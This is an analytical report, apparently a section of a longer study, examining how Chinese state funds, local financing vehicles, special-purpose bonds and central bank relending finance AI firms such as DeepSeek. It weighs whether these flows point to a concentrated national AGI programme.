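The Big Fund had not publicly backed any developer of large language models when the Financial Times reported in May 2026 that it was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家大基金據報洽談領投DeepSeek首輪融資，估值或達450億美元* (2026). DeepSeek closed the round on 16 June with about 51 billion yuan. The national AI fund, an offshoot of the Big Fund, put in only about 980 million, according to Caixin, or 1.9 per cent of the total. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to the newsletter ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*.

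Company records support these figures. 東方財富網's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that in July the database Qichacha listed two new shareholders in DeepSeek's main company. The AI fund held about 0.28 per cent, and a partnership containing the other outside investors held about 8.52 per cent. If 0.28 per cent cost 980 million yuan, the whole company was worth 350 billion yuan, which is the valuation Caixin gives. Tencent owned just over a third of the partnership, so its 10 billion yuan bought about 2.8 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies about the same valuation. The state fund therefore seems to have paid the same price per share as Tencent, rather than the higher price that a disguised subsidy would have involved.

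The fund got better terms than private investors, though. Private investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, had no voting rights, and could not sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, which relays a report by The Information, an American technology news site. The AI fund bought its shares directly and kept its votes. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* adds that the five-year rule did not apply to the fund, but notes that Reuters could not independently verify the terms. The company records support part of this account, since they list the fund, but not Tencent, as a direct shareholder. They don't show whether the fund has any special rights beyond its votes.

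Without such rights, its 0.28 per cent holding gives it little power, because Liang controls about 84 per cent of the company, according to ciw.news. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) also presents the round as strengthening his position. A direct shareholder may, however, see more of the company's accounts and plans, which could be more useful to a ministry than the votes.

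The AI fund also invested in Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot. Caixin says that the fund took part in Moonshot's Series F round, which valued the company at $35 billion, but gives no sum. According to the commentary on Sina, the round raised more than $3.5 billion and the fund led it. A lead investor usually contributes one of the largest amounts, but the commentary is a self-published tally and Caixin's wording is more cautious. Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported in July that a technology fund linked to the national social security fund had also become a Moonshot shareholder.

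The best-documented deal is the one with Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported that the agreements were signed on 1 September. Kuaishou announced the deal to the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Caixin reports the terms as 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 per cent of Kling's mainland company.

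| Recipient | What the AI fund paid | Stake | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, first round | About 980 million yuan | About 0.28% | Company records for the stake, press for the sum |
| DeepSeek, second round | About 1 billion yuan | Unknown | Press report |
| Moonshot, Series F | Unknown | Unknown | Press report |
| Kling | 1.4 billion yuan | About 1.14% | Stock exchange announcement |

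None of this came from the industry ministry, which named no recipients in October 2026. Companies and journalists disclosed the deals.

DeepSeek's second round, later that month, changed the distribution of state money more than any of the fund's own deals. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. State investors supplied 27 per cent, up from 2 per cent in the first round. China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life were among those that each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays in Chinese.

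The 27 per cent is a share of the new money, about 28.5 billion yuan, not of the company. If the round sold, hypothetically, 15 per cent of DeepSeek, the state investors would have bought about 4 per cent. If they joined through Liang's partnership, as Tencent did in June, they would have no votes.

The AI fund contributed only about 1 billion of the 28.5 billion. Nearly all the state money came from state-owned or state-controlled companies that also invest for profit, so an analyst who watched only the national funds would have missed that money. Over both rounds, state investors provided about 19 per cent of the total.

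That share may be an underestimate, because some of the investors in DeepSeek's venture backers are probably state-owned. Venture firms were DeepSeek's third-largest source of money, after technology companies and the state. Over the two rounds, Monolith put in 10.5 billion yuan, IDG Capital 6.5 billion and Boyu Capital 3.5 billion. Wang reports that the state supplied 82 per cent of new venture money in 2024. If the same were true of these three firms, another 17 billion yuan would count as state money, and the state's share would rise from 19 to about 30 per cent. The true figure is probably below 30 per cent, since successful firms such as IDG can attract private and foreign money more easily than most.

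### Measuring the concentration

Two simple measures describe how concentrated a fund's investments are. One is the share that went to the largest recipient. The other is the sum of the squared shares, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first recipient's share of the money, s₂ the second's, and so on. H is 1 if one company gets everything, 0.5 if two companies get half each, and 0.01 if a hundred companies get equal amounts. Squaring gives large recipients more weight, so a fund that gives half its money to one laboratory and divides the rest among many others has an H above 0.25.

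The AI fund's deals with published sums total 3.38 billion yuan. DeepSeek received 1.98 billion (59 per cent) over two rounds, and Kling received 1.4 billion (41 per cent). H is therefore 0.59² + 0.41², or about 0.51, close to the 0.5 for two equal recipients.

In the likelihood example earlier, learning that most of a fund had gone to one laboratory raised the estimate of a crash programme from 10 to 63 per cent. DeepSeek's 59 per cent is weaker evidence, because 3.38 billion yuan is less than 6 per cent of the fund and the known deals are the ones most likely to attract reporters.

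The Sina tally shows how quickly the result changes. It lists about 16 deals by the AI fund up to 22 October, with about 5.4 billion yuan of traceable spending. They include stakes in the speech and language-model company iFlytek, the robot makers DeepRobotics and Galbot, and the cybersecurity firm Chaitin. The fund holds nearly 9 per cent of Chaitin, a far larger stake than it has in DeepSeek or Kling. Adding the 1 billion yuan from DeepSeek's second round brings the traced total to 6.4 billion. About 3 billion of that went to companies other than DeepSeek and Kling, and the table divides it in different ways.

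| Deals counted | Total (billion yuan) | Largest recipient | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Kling only | 3.4 | DeepSeek, 59% | 0.51 |
| Adding Moonshot, assuming 1 billion yuan | 4.4 | DeepSeek, 45% | 0.36 |
| Adding Moonshot, assuming 10 billion yuan | 13.4 | Moonshot, 75% | 0.59 |
| Sina tally, other money split equally among 14 companies | 6.4 | DeepSeek, 31% | 0.16 |
| Sina tally, other money all to one company | 6.4 | That company, 47% | 0.37 |

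The undisclosed investment in Moonshot alone can move H from 0.36 to 0.59 and change which company comes first. The equal split in the fourth row and the single recipient in the fifth are equally artificial, so the traced deals are consistent with any H from 0.16 to 0.37 even if the tally is complete. The remaining 54 billion yuan or so could move H much further. The fund is less than two years into its 13-year term and has probably not spent most of that money, so its final concentration depends on decisions its managers have yet to make.

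The measure also doesn't show how much a laboratory depends on the fund. DeepSeek received 59 per cent of the fund's published spending, but that money is only 1.3 per cent of the 156.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek has raised. Zhidongxi reported an October price of 19 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. At that price, the fund's two payments to DeepSeek would buy about 830 chips, fewer than the 1,024 in each of the modest centres that the industry ministry once asked for.

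Other national investors have spread their money widely. According to the Sina tally, the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, has invested in 100 companies. At least 36 of them are in AI, including 13 chip designers, nine robotics firms and six model developers. A 26-billion-yuan China Mobile fund has backed 58 projects, about 43 of them in AI, quantum computing or robotics.

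The concentration is easier to see in state-linked money as a whole. State investors put about 29.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek in roughly four months. That is roughly a quarter to a half of what guidance funds appear to invest in all Chinese AI in a year (54 to 129 billion yuan, as estimated earlier), and far above the NBER study's average of $19 million per firm. This is the strongest evidence so far that Beijing is choosing champions.

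But private investors were concentrating on the same companies. Chinese AI firms raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). DeepSeek's first round was about a sixth of that size, and only 2 per cent of the round was state money.

### The national data-centre network

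Besides taking shares in a laboratory, the state could favour it by building computing power and giving it first use. The largest state plan for computing power is a $295 billion data-centre network, first reported in Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. These people said that discussions were at an early stage and that details could change. The NDRC and other agencies were still drafting the plan, which would supplement government money with bank loans and private capital. With the power grid included, the total could reach at least $735 billion.

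The plan seems designed for wide use rather than for a single laboratory. It would join scattered sites into one network by 2028 so that hospitals, transport authorities and city governments can use AI more widely. An analyst at Forrester Research told Bloomberg that pooling would give businesses broader access to high-performance computing and speed up the development of new models. A pool would also make it easier for Beijing to lend one developer a large block of chips, but training a single model works best with the chips in one place.

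China already had 42 clusters of 10,000 AI chips across eight computing hubs, according to 鉅亨網's *25兆元人民幣規模 中國啟動「六張網」超級基建*. If the clusters were all the same size, each would hold 2.4 per cent of the chips and H would be 0.024. A crash programme would more likely produce a handful of sites with several hundred thousand chips each. The same report forecasts that investment in the computing network will exceed 400 billion yuan in 2026 and 2 trillion over five years, which fits Bloomberg's figure.

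Those sums are part of a much larger building programme called the Six Networks, which also covers water, electricity, telecommunications, logistics and underground pipes. 鉅亨網 puts the whole programme at 20 to 25 trillion yuan over five years, so the computing network would be about a tenth of it, and the electricity grid would get more than twice as much as the computing network. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* lists the slowing economy, American technology restrictions and coordination between ministries among the obstacles. A government preparing to race for AGI would also need more electricity, but it would have no particular reason to build underground pipes.

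Since Bloomberg's report the plan has moved from private drafts to public coordination. On 19 August the NDRC met the two grid companies, the three telecoms operators and computing firms to set up a joint mechanism to coordinate the computing, electricity and telecommunications networks, according to Yicai's *“六张网”协调调度机制建立，推动重大项目加快落地* (2026). The article presents the operators' work on the network as a way to reduce scattered sites, duplicated construction and idle capacity in the provinces. In late November the industry ministry, the NDRC and a third government body issued a roadmap to 2030. *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) reports that the roadmap calls for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards and faster links between hubs and areas of high demand. By 鉅亨網's count, China already had dozens of clusters of about that size.

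The $295 billion figure still rests on anonymous sources and media estimates. The August meeting and the November roadmap show that Beijing is building a network, but neither commits Beijing to spending that sum. The network is good evidence that the state wants much more computing power, but not that it wants that power for AGI.

### Choosing champions or following investors

The AI fund's change of direction is the first piece of evidence that Beijing may be choosing champions. The official who presented the fund emphasised robots, and its terms favour early investment in small companies. Yet all three of the direct investments that Caixin counts as disclosed are in leading model developers, one of them worth 350 billion yuan at the time. The Sina tally includes robot makers and a cybersecurity firm, which weakens this evidence, but the best-known deals still look odd for a fund meant to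 help small firms.

Before DeepSeek's first funding round, Liang repeatedly told investors that the company would pursue AGI, and The Decoder reports that he put basic research ahead of short-term profit. State investors bought in knowing this. Continued state funding for a laboratory without profits is one of the patterns that a national drive would predict. But Tencent and CATL accepted the same aims on worse terms, so it is hard to treat state investors' willingness to wait for profits as a sign of a special policy.

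A small state stake can also attract private investors. Beraja and colleagues found that when state and private funds backed the same AI firm, the state invested first in 71 per cent of cases. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a state fund had chosen the company directly than when the state's money had arrived through another fund, especially if the company had produced little software. This suggests that other investors might have taken a direct state stake in DeepSeek, whatever its cost, as a sign that Beijing approved of the company.

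DeepSeek hardly needed the state's endorsement to attract investors. An industry source quoted in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (2026) said the question was no longer whether institutions would invest but who would be allowed to. Private money also came first, the reverse of the order Beraja and colleagues usually found. Liang's hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek until 2026, Kuaishou had built Kling, and Moonshot was on its sixth lettered round. A private firm may also lead the round when a state investor backs a company that openly wants AGI. Alibaba Cloud led a 2-billion-yuan round for ShengShu, which is building a model meant to simulate human perception, and the China Internet Investment Fund was one of several other investors, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup ShengShu raises 2 billion yuan to advance artificial general intelligence*.

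The followers' explanation clearly fits the first half of 2026 better. The AI fund paid the market price for less than 2 per cent of a round that did not need its money, then took further stakes in DeepSeek's competitors. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' account of Chinese industrial policy. A crash programme, by contrast, would normally give one or two teams more than the market would.

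The October round is harder to interpret, because the state's share of the money rose more than tenfold in four months. Beijing may have told state-owned companies to invest, but the companies also had commercial reasons to do so. China Mobile and China Telecom sell computing power, and Yicai reports that China Mobile's revenue from AI computing grew by 130 per cent in the first half of the year, to 5.3 billion yuan. A large shareholding in DeepSeek could help them win an important customer. Investment banks earn fees when companies list on the stock market. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes state money as a driving force across Chinese technology investment, well beyond AGI. In a market where state capital supplies most of the new money for venture funds, 27 per cent is not an unusually high share.

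Zhidongxi reports that rising server prices were another reason DeepSeek doubled the size of the round. The cost of the eight-chip Nvidia server reportedly rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. The company asked for more money for its own reasons, and state investors supplied about a quarter of it.

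China Mobile and China Telecom deserve more attention than the AI fund's 0.28 per cent. They now own part of DeepSeek and are due to run most of the national computing network. If they gave DeepSeek cheap or preferential use of state-financed data centres, the state would be backing one laboratory on a scale that would not appear in any fund's accounts. The investments so far do not show that they have done so. The operators' customer contracts and the network's allocation of chips would be better evidence of whether the state favours one laboratory than DeepSeek's shareholder list.

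## Local financing vehicles and special bonds

China's cities and provinces also pay for computing centres and buy stakes in AI companies, largely outside the budgets that analysts usually read. Local government financing vehicles (LGFVs) record their borrowing in company accounts. Special-purpose bonds belong to a separate "government funds" budget, as Yicai's *China Retains USD638.3 Billion Special Bond Quota to Fund Local Projects* explains. Local governments can issue up to 4.4 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds in 2026, about ten times the central science budget, and a small part of that sum could pay for a large AI programme.

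### How a city can pay for a computing centre

Suppose a city government wants a computing centre that costs 1 billion yuan (an invented figure) and also wants to help a local AI start-up.

1. The city issues 200 million yuan of special-purpose bonds and passes the money to a subsidiary of its LGFV as project capital. This is the share of a project's cost that the owners must put up before banks will lend the rest.
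2. The subsidiary borrows the other 800 million from state banks and builds the centre.
3. It rents out the chips. If the market rent is 300 million yuan a year and the subsidiary charges 250 million, its tenants receive a subsidy of 50 million. The subsidiary reports a lower profit, and no budget records a subsidy.
4. The city gives local firms compute vouchers, which cover part of their rent. The vouchers are ordinary public spending, but the money returns to the subsidiary as rent and helps to repay the loans.
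5. The LGFV puts 100 million yuan, perhaps borrowed, into a venture fund as a limited partner. The fund buys shares in the start-up.

The city's main budget shows only the vouchers, probably under science or industry. The bond appears in the second budget, and the bank loans and fund stake appear in the accounts of companies that may publish very little.

LGFVs enter the computing business both to help the local economy and to find a new line of work for themselves, according to *算力风暴* (Wen and Wang, 2025), from the Chinese rating agency Dagong. Some of the buying is done through public tenders. One, published by Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, is for AI servers, ordinary servers, network switches and three years of maintenance. The stated basis for the order is a city plan and the needs of "potential" customers.

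Local plans also show whom officials expect to use the chips. The Chongqing municipal government's draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, sets a target of 110,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip can do in a number format common in AI. About 110,000 such chips would be enough for a very large training cluster, but the plan aims for more than 10,000 companies to use the computing, or about 11 chips each. The target covers all the computing the city's hub can allocate, including capacity brought in from Xinjiang.

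### What the rules allow

On 25 December 2024 the State Council published a document that widened the uses of special-purpose bonds. Officials had previously worked from a list of permitted sectors. Now any project can apply unless it is on a list of banned ones, according to Zhang (2024) in *Negative list steers special bonds to crucial projects*. Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024) lists government offices, vanity projects and theme parks among the banned projects. Local governments may also use the bonds as project capital for information technology infrastructure. Cheng (2025) in *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System* calls this the biggest change to the bonds in ten years.

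Bond money still cannot go toward wages or running costs, so a city can use it to build a laboratory and fill it with servers but not to pay the researchers. Putting bond money into a venture fund gets round this limit, because a company that sells shares to the fund can spend the proceeds on salaries.

*Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), issued in January, sets rules for the funds, telling governments to provide "patient capital" and to stop copying one another's funds. It defines a government investment fund as one a government sets up through its budget, alone or with "social capital". The CSET translators note that this Chinese term covers money from state-owned companies and state banks, so an LGFV's contribution can count as outside capital.

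Provincial rules define government contributions more exactly. The Fujian finance department's fund rules of May 2025 count money from any of three government budgets as a government contribution, including money that the province gives a state company to invest in a fund. Chongqing's rules of February 2026 put funds that state companies finance themselves in a separate class. If an LGFV borrows from a bank and invests the loan, the fund may belong to this second class, in which case the investment does not appear in the city's budget.

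Beijing has been tightening control of the funds since 2025. In July 2025 the state planning agency proposed in a draft that funds should limit how much they put into any one company and must not add to local governments' hidden debt (GMT8 Press, *Government investment funds must not indirectly increase local government hidden debt*, 2025). Trial rules on where the funds may invest followed in December. In June 2026 the State Council told counties and urban districts not to set up new government funds, except in special cases, and ordered a crackdown on loans disguised as share purchases (Wang Jinghua, *从扩规模到提质量*, 2026). A limit on investment in any one company, like the national venture fund's rules, would get in the way of a crash programme.

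### Bond money in venture funds

From June 2019 local governments could not use special-purpose bonds to buy shares, because the central government feared excessive borrowing. After the rules changed, Beijing was the first to do so, with a 10 billion yuan bond due to be issued on 26 June 2025 (Chen 2025, *Beijing Is First Chinese Local Gov't to Tap Special Bonds*). By 24 November local governments had disclosed 82.5 billion yuan of such bonds (Chen 2025, *Chinese Localities Issue Nearly USD12 Billion Special Bonds for Gov't Investment Funds*). The table lists the cases with published amounts and also draws on Trivium China's *More localities issue debt to fund venture investments* (2025) and Yicai's *Chinese Local Gov'ts Sell USD7.4 Billion of Special Bonds*.

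| Issuer | Amount (billion yuan) | Disclosed in 2025 | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 10 | June | City guidance fund |
| Shanghai | 10 | August and November | Future Industry Fund (8), Pujiang Chuangyuan Fund (2) |
| Guangdong | 10 | November | Provincial investment fund |
| Jiangsu | 9 | August | Provincial guidance fund |
| Shenzhen | 6.5 | November | City investment fund |
| Sichuan | 5 | November | Chengdu Venture Capital |
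| Guangzhou | 2 | August | City guidance fund |

None of these recipients is a dedicated AI fund. Beijing's guidance fund supports AI along with other emerging industries, and it already had 250 billion yuan before the bond.

A shortage of cash best explains the timing. Yicai quotes a researcher at a rating agency who attributes the bonds to slower growth in local revenue and pressure on spending. The regions that issued them fit this explanation. In its quarterly review of LGFVs for late 2024, S&P's Chinese arm lists Sichuan, Guangdong and Shanghai among the regions where land sales had fallen by more than 40 per cent in the first nine months of that year. Land sales had helped to pay for local funds, and a year later all three regions were borrowing to finance those funds.

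Special-purpose bonds are an awkward way to finance start-ups because they are supposed to be repaid from a project's steady income, which young companies rarely provide. Wen Laicheng, a finance professor, told Yicai that Beijing's bond was a kind of experiment and carried real risks because some of the fund's investments could easily fail. Buyers of the bonds, which have the top credit rating, take little of that risk because the local government has to repay them even if every start-up fails.

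### Two large projects without descriptions

Official bond tables are the best public evidence on local computing projects, because they list each project and its cost. *上海市2025年市级地方政府债券资金使用情况表*, from the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Finance, shows about 79 billion yuan of special-purpose bonds that the city government used in 2025. Metro and suburban railway lines took about 33 billion and land purchases about 26 billion, but the two largest single entries are 8 billion for the Future Industry Fund and 6 billion for an "ultra-large-scale information infrastructure project".

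The table has no description of this project. The name of the company that runs it, Aidixi, sounds like the English letters IDC, a common abbreviation for "internet data centre". That is only a hint, but a data centre is also the most natural reading of the project's title. The table lists the project under "industrialisation projects", along with three smaller ones with equally vague names.

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Finance's *北京市2025年限额调整地方政府债券资金安排表* discloses even less. It lists "New infrastructure project C", at 3.4 billion yuan, and "New infrastructure project D", at 3.6 billion, both in the city's main economic development zone. Together they account for 28 per cent of the special-purpose bonds in the table. The titles of three much smaller projects, worth 305 million yuan in total, identify them as infrastructure for self-driving cars. Officials had less reason to conceal the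 name of an ordinary data centre, so C and D may involve something more sensitive, such as chip production.

The three unexplained projects received 13 billion yuan in total, enough to buy about 5,500 chips at the Chinese price for Nvidia servers in October 2026, or about 27,000 at prices abroad. Bank loans could multiply either number. These projects are the best lead in the bond records to any concealed AI programme, but they belong to two different cities, and the money is as likely to benefit a cloud provider or a chip factory as an AGI laboratory.

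By contrast, the clearest case of bond money for frontier research is openly labelled. Shanghai provided 420 million yuan in 2024 for the permanent premises of Pujiang Laboratory, better known abroad as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Finance. The bureau's allocation table for 2026 adds 500 million. The city used general bonds, which count towards the deficit, and evidently saw no need to conceal the laboratory's funding.

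Most local projects with technological names are more mundane. A 2025 financial assessment by the accounting firm Henan Hongli covers 700 million yuan of special-purpose bonds for an industrial park in Zhengzhou named for the "intelligent" internet of things. The accountants calculated that the park's income would cover its debt payments 1.22 times, so an 18 per cent shortfall in income would leave just enough to make them. They took the assumptions behind that forecast from the organisation responsible for the project, which was seeking the bond funding. A keyword search for AI spending could easily include this park, although its finances depend on ordinary project income.

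### The Hangzhou fund

A fund registered in Hangzhou on 24 September 2026 shows how hard it is to follow even a small, well-documented sum. Partners in the fund, the Zhejiang Zhipu Jiangmen Cognitive Intelligence Venture Capital Partnership, have promised 1 billion yuan. These details come from a press release by QuantGroup, one of the investors, which cites company registration records (ACN Newswire, 2026).

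Two partners backed by local government hold 60 per cent of the fund, or 600 million yuan. One, Hangzhou Shangcheng Linghang Venture Capital, is named after Shangcheng district, where the fund is registered. The other is a partnership named after Hangzhou's urban investment company, and "urban investment" is the usual Chinese term for an LGFV. This partnership may be the same as the Hangzhou City Investment Industry Fund, which has 10 billion yuan of registered capital and bought shares in Zhipu in March 2025, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025). If so, adding up the two funds' registered capital would count its share of the new fund twice.

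Zhipu is an investor in the 1 billion yuan fund, although the fund's name suggests that the city is giving Zhipu the money. A Zhipu affiliate is one of the four partners that hold the other 40 per cent. The fund may invest only in unlisted companies, so it cannot invest in Zhipu, which has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. It could still invest in start-ups that use Zhipu's models, which would help Zhipu's business but not pay for its research. An earlier fund led by Zhipu, worth 1.3 billion yuan, had invested in more than 30 AI companies by the end of 2025, an average of at most about 43 million yuan per company.

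The partners have until September 2031 to pay. The two local partners would contribute 120 million yuan a year if they paid in equal yearly amounts, but they could pay almost nothing before 2031. It is also unclear where they will get the money. The city could fund them from its budget, or they could borrow, sell older investments or use income from other businesses. An outsider would need the accounts of both partners, and probably those of their parent companies, to find out.

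At the October server price, 600 million yuan would buy about 250 Nvidia chips. Even if all the money went to AI, the fund would be much stronger evidence of Hangzhou's wish to attract AI companies than of a national effort to build AGI.

### How much AI spending could be here

There is no official total for AI spending through local government financing vehicles and special-purpose bonds. The nearest official category, "new-type infrastructure", received 7.87 billion yuan from 1 January to 20 June 2026, according to *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望* (Cao, 2026). That was less than half a per cent of the 1.67 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds. The category misses some projects, since Shanghai's single project of 2025 received three-quarters as much.

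A computing centre could also fall under one of two broad categories, municipal and industrial-park infrastructure (514 billion yuan) or "other" (239 billion). The estimate below allows for this. It mixes 2025 and 2026 figures and shows only the order of magnitude.

| Where the money could be | Assumption | Billion yuan a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bond money in venture funds | 23% of the 82.5 billion disclosed in 2025 reaches AI firms, the guidance funds' past share | 19 |
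| "New-type infrastructure" | All of it is AI, at twice the half-year figure | 16 |
| The unexplained Shanghai and Beijing projects | All of it is AI | 13 |
| Industrial parks and "other" | 5% is AI, a guess, at twice the half-year figure | 75 |

The first three rows add up to about 48 billion yuan ($7 billion). The fourth row would raise the total to between 110 and 125 billion, depending on how much it overlaps with the third. The first row also overlaps with the earlier estimate of investment by guidance funds, so adding the full total to the national range of 75 to 310 billion would count some money twice.

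Bank loans on top of the bonds could make the real sum larger. In the invented example, each yuan of bonds supports five yuan of building. LGFVs' own borrowing and investment are left out, and nobody appears to have counted how much of that goes to AI.

### The limits of the debt clean-up

LGFVs cannot expand this spending freely, because Beijing is trying to clear the debts they ran up for local governments. Officials call these debts "hidden" because they fall outside the official debt limits, and local governments must clear them by the end of 2028. In November 2024 the national legislature let local governments replace 6 trillion yuan of hidden debt with official bonds, and the finance minister added another 4 trillion from future bond quotas. The amount that local governments themselves had to find by 2028 fell from 14.3 trillion yuan to 2.3 trillion, according to the Chinese arm of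 S&P (2024), in *“十万亿”化债，释放了什么信号*. The swap accounts for most of the drop, and the rest is housing debt due after 2028.

The swap lowers local governments' interest costs and postpones repayments, which leaves them more money for new projects, including AI projects. But it also takes up much of their capacity to issue bonds. Bonds for clearing debt came to 3.68 trillion yuan in 2025, more than a third of all local government bonds, according to CCXI's *2025年城投行业“十大”热词盘点* (2026). In the first half of 2026, local governments issued 1.63 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds to replace hidden debt, about 200 times what they issued for "new-type infrastructure".

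Borrowing by the LGFVs themselves has become harder. In the first ten months of 2024 they repaid more on their bonds than they raised from new ones. A review of the third quarter of 2025 by CCXI, another rating agency, describes continued vetting of new bonds, the closure of financing vehicles and penalties for officials who create new hidden debt. An LGFV that secretly borrowed for a giant computing cluster would break the rules that Beijing is enforcing most strictly on LGFVs.

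The same pressure gives LGFVs a reason to describe their work as AI. Beijing wants them to become ordinary companies with their own income. With new borrowing under strict control, taking part in government funds gives them access to public money and may later bring in profits, as Zhou Xiaoqing (2025) argues in *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营*. A company that used to build roads can present a computing centre as proof of its transformation. Growth in LGFVs' AI projects may therefore reflect their need for new business more than national priorities.

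### What local money follows

Cities usually want local benefits in return for their investment. When Hangzhou's state investors joined Zhipu's funding round in March 2025, the Beijing-based company said it would use the money to improve its language model and to support businesses in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, and the wider Yangtze River Delta, according to Verdict's *China’s Zhipu AI raises $137m*. Officials who change posts every few years also have a reason to prefer a building or a new employer to research that may take a decade. DiPippo and colleagues list geographic restrictions among the structural weaknesses of local funds, and the State Council has had to discourage cities from using funds to lure companies away from their neighbours, a kind of competition that would do little for a national AGI programme.

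Beijing is also giving up some control over what the bonds pay for. In April 2026 it expanded a pilot scheme in which provinces approve their own projects, from 10 provinces to 14, plus the new city of Xiong'an. By Cao's count, the 14 provinces issued 83 per cent of new special-purpose bonds in the first half of the year. If Beijing were using these bonds for a secret national project, it would be more likely to choose the projects itself, although it could still privately instruct individual provinces.

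A large total for local AI spending, even one well above 125 billion yuan, would be weak evidence of a hidden AGI effort, because thousands of local decisions to attract employers, fill industrial parks and rescue struggling LGFVs could produce it. The evidence would be much stronger if several provinces issued bonds for the same laboratory, or if Beijing exempted AI computing from the limits on local debt. Identifying the customers of Shanghai's information infrastructure project and Beijing's projects C and D would also help.

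## Policy banks and central bank relending

Banks supply most of the money for projects like these. In the example of the city computing centre, 800 million of the 1 billion yuan was bank debt. Chinese lenders' outstanding yuan loans totalled 282.6 trillion yuan at the end of June 2026, according to the People's Bank of China's *中国货币政策执行报告* ("China Monetary Policy Implementation Report"). That is more than 600 times the central science budget. Beijing steers part of this credit through relending and the policy banks, and that part does not appear in a budget.

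### How relending works

In a relending programme, the central bank lends to a bank that has already lent to a company. The People's Bank of China opened its technology relending programme in April 2024. People's Daily Online's *PBOC unveils relending facility for tech innovation, transformation* (2024) and a Chongqing government guide for companies (2026) describe how the programme works.

1. Officials draw up a list of candidate companies and projects. In Chongqing, an industrial project must cost more than 2 million yuan and include new equipment, and construction alone does not qualify.
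2. One of 21 eligible banks decides whether to lend to the company.
3. The bank applies to the central bank, which lends it 60 per cent of the loan's principal for a year, at 1.25 per cent since January 2026. The bank can extend this twice, so the cheap money lasts three years at most.
4. The company pays less interest than it otherwise would.
5. If the company defaults, the bank takes the loss.

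The central bank says that banks in a sister programme for private companies make their own lending decisions and carry the risk. It also calls the relending rate favourable compared with what banks pay for wholesale funding, the money they borrow from financial markets. The rate is barely lower than what banks pay for deposits, which in June 2026 averaged 1.28 per cent on new fixed-term deposits, compared with 1.25 per cent for relending. A bank with plenty of deposits therefore has little financial reason to change its lending, although it may still want to please its regulators.

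The treasury carries some of the banks' risk indirectly, because it owns them and tops up their capital. In September 2026 eight state financial companies, including ICBC, Agricultural Bank of China and the Export-Import Bank of China, announced plans to raise 360 billion yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸8家中央金融機構獲注資 首期7155億特別國債發行* (2026). The finance ministry is to supply 300 billion of it, after putting 500 billion into four large state banks in the previous round. The companies presented the new capital as a precaution. It protects them against both bad property loans and bad loans to AI companies, so no share of it can be reliably assigned to AI.

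### What a cheap loan is worth

The value of a cheap loan to the borrower is the interest it saves:

subsidy per year = amount borrowed × (market rate − rate the borrower pays)

Companies paid an average of 3.04 per cent on new loans in June 2026, according to the central bank. Loans under the technology programme cost about 2.7 per cent, officials said at a July press conference, according to a translation carried by Webull. The treasury also pays 1.5 percentage points of the interest on loans for new equipment, up from 1 point, according to Global Times' *NDRC doubles tech relending to $165.6b* (2026). If the 2.7 per cent is the rate before the treasury's payment, which seems likely, a company borrowing under the programme for new AI equipment pays 1.2 per cent.

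| Loan of 100 million yuan | Rate the company pays | Interest per year | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | 3.04% | 3.04 million | none |
| With relending | 2.7% | 2.70 million | 0.34 million |
| With relending and the treasury's payment | 1.2% | 1.20 million | 1.84 million |

The treasury's payment accounts for 1.5 million yuan of the 1.84 million saved in each of the first two years, and the lower bank rate accounts for the rest. Over a five-year loan, with the principal due at the end and the treasury paying for only the first two years, the borrower saves 4.7 million yuan in total. An analyst who records the loan as 100 million yuan of state support overstates the support by a factor of about 21.

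Smaller private companies can get much less. Under a finance ministry notice on loans to smaller private firms (2026), the treasury pays 1.5 percentage points of the interest for up to two years on up to 50 million yuan of loans per company. A company can therefore receive at most 1.5 million yuan, less than a tenth of the price of the eight-chip Nvidia server mentioned earlier. The subsidy is open to farms and fish processors as well as AI companies.

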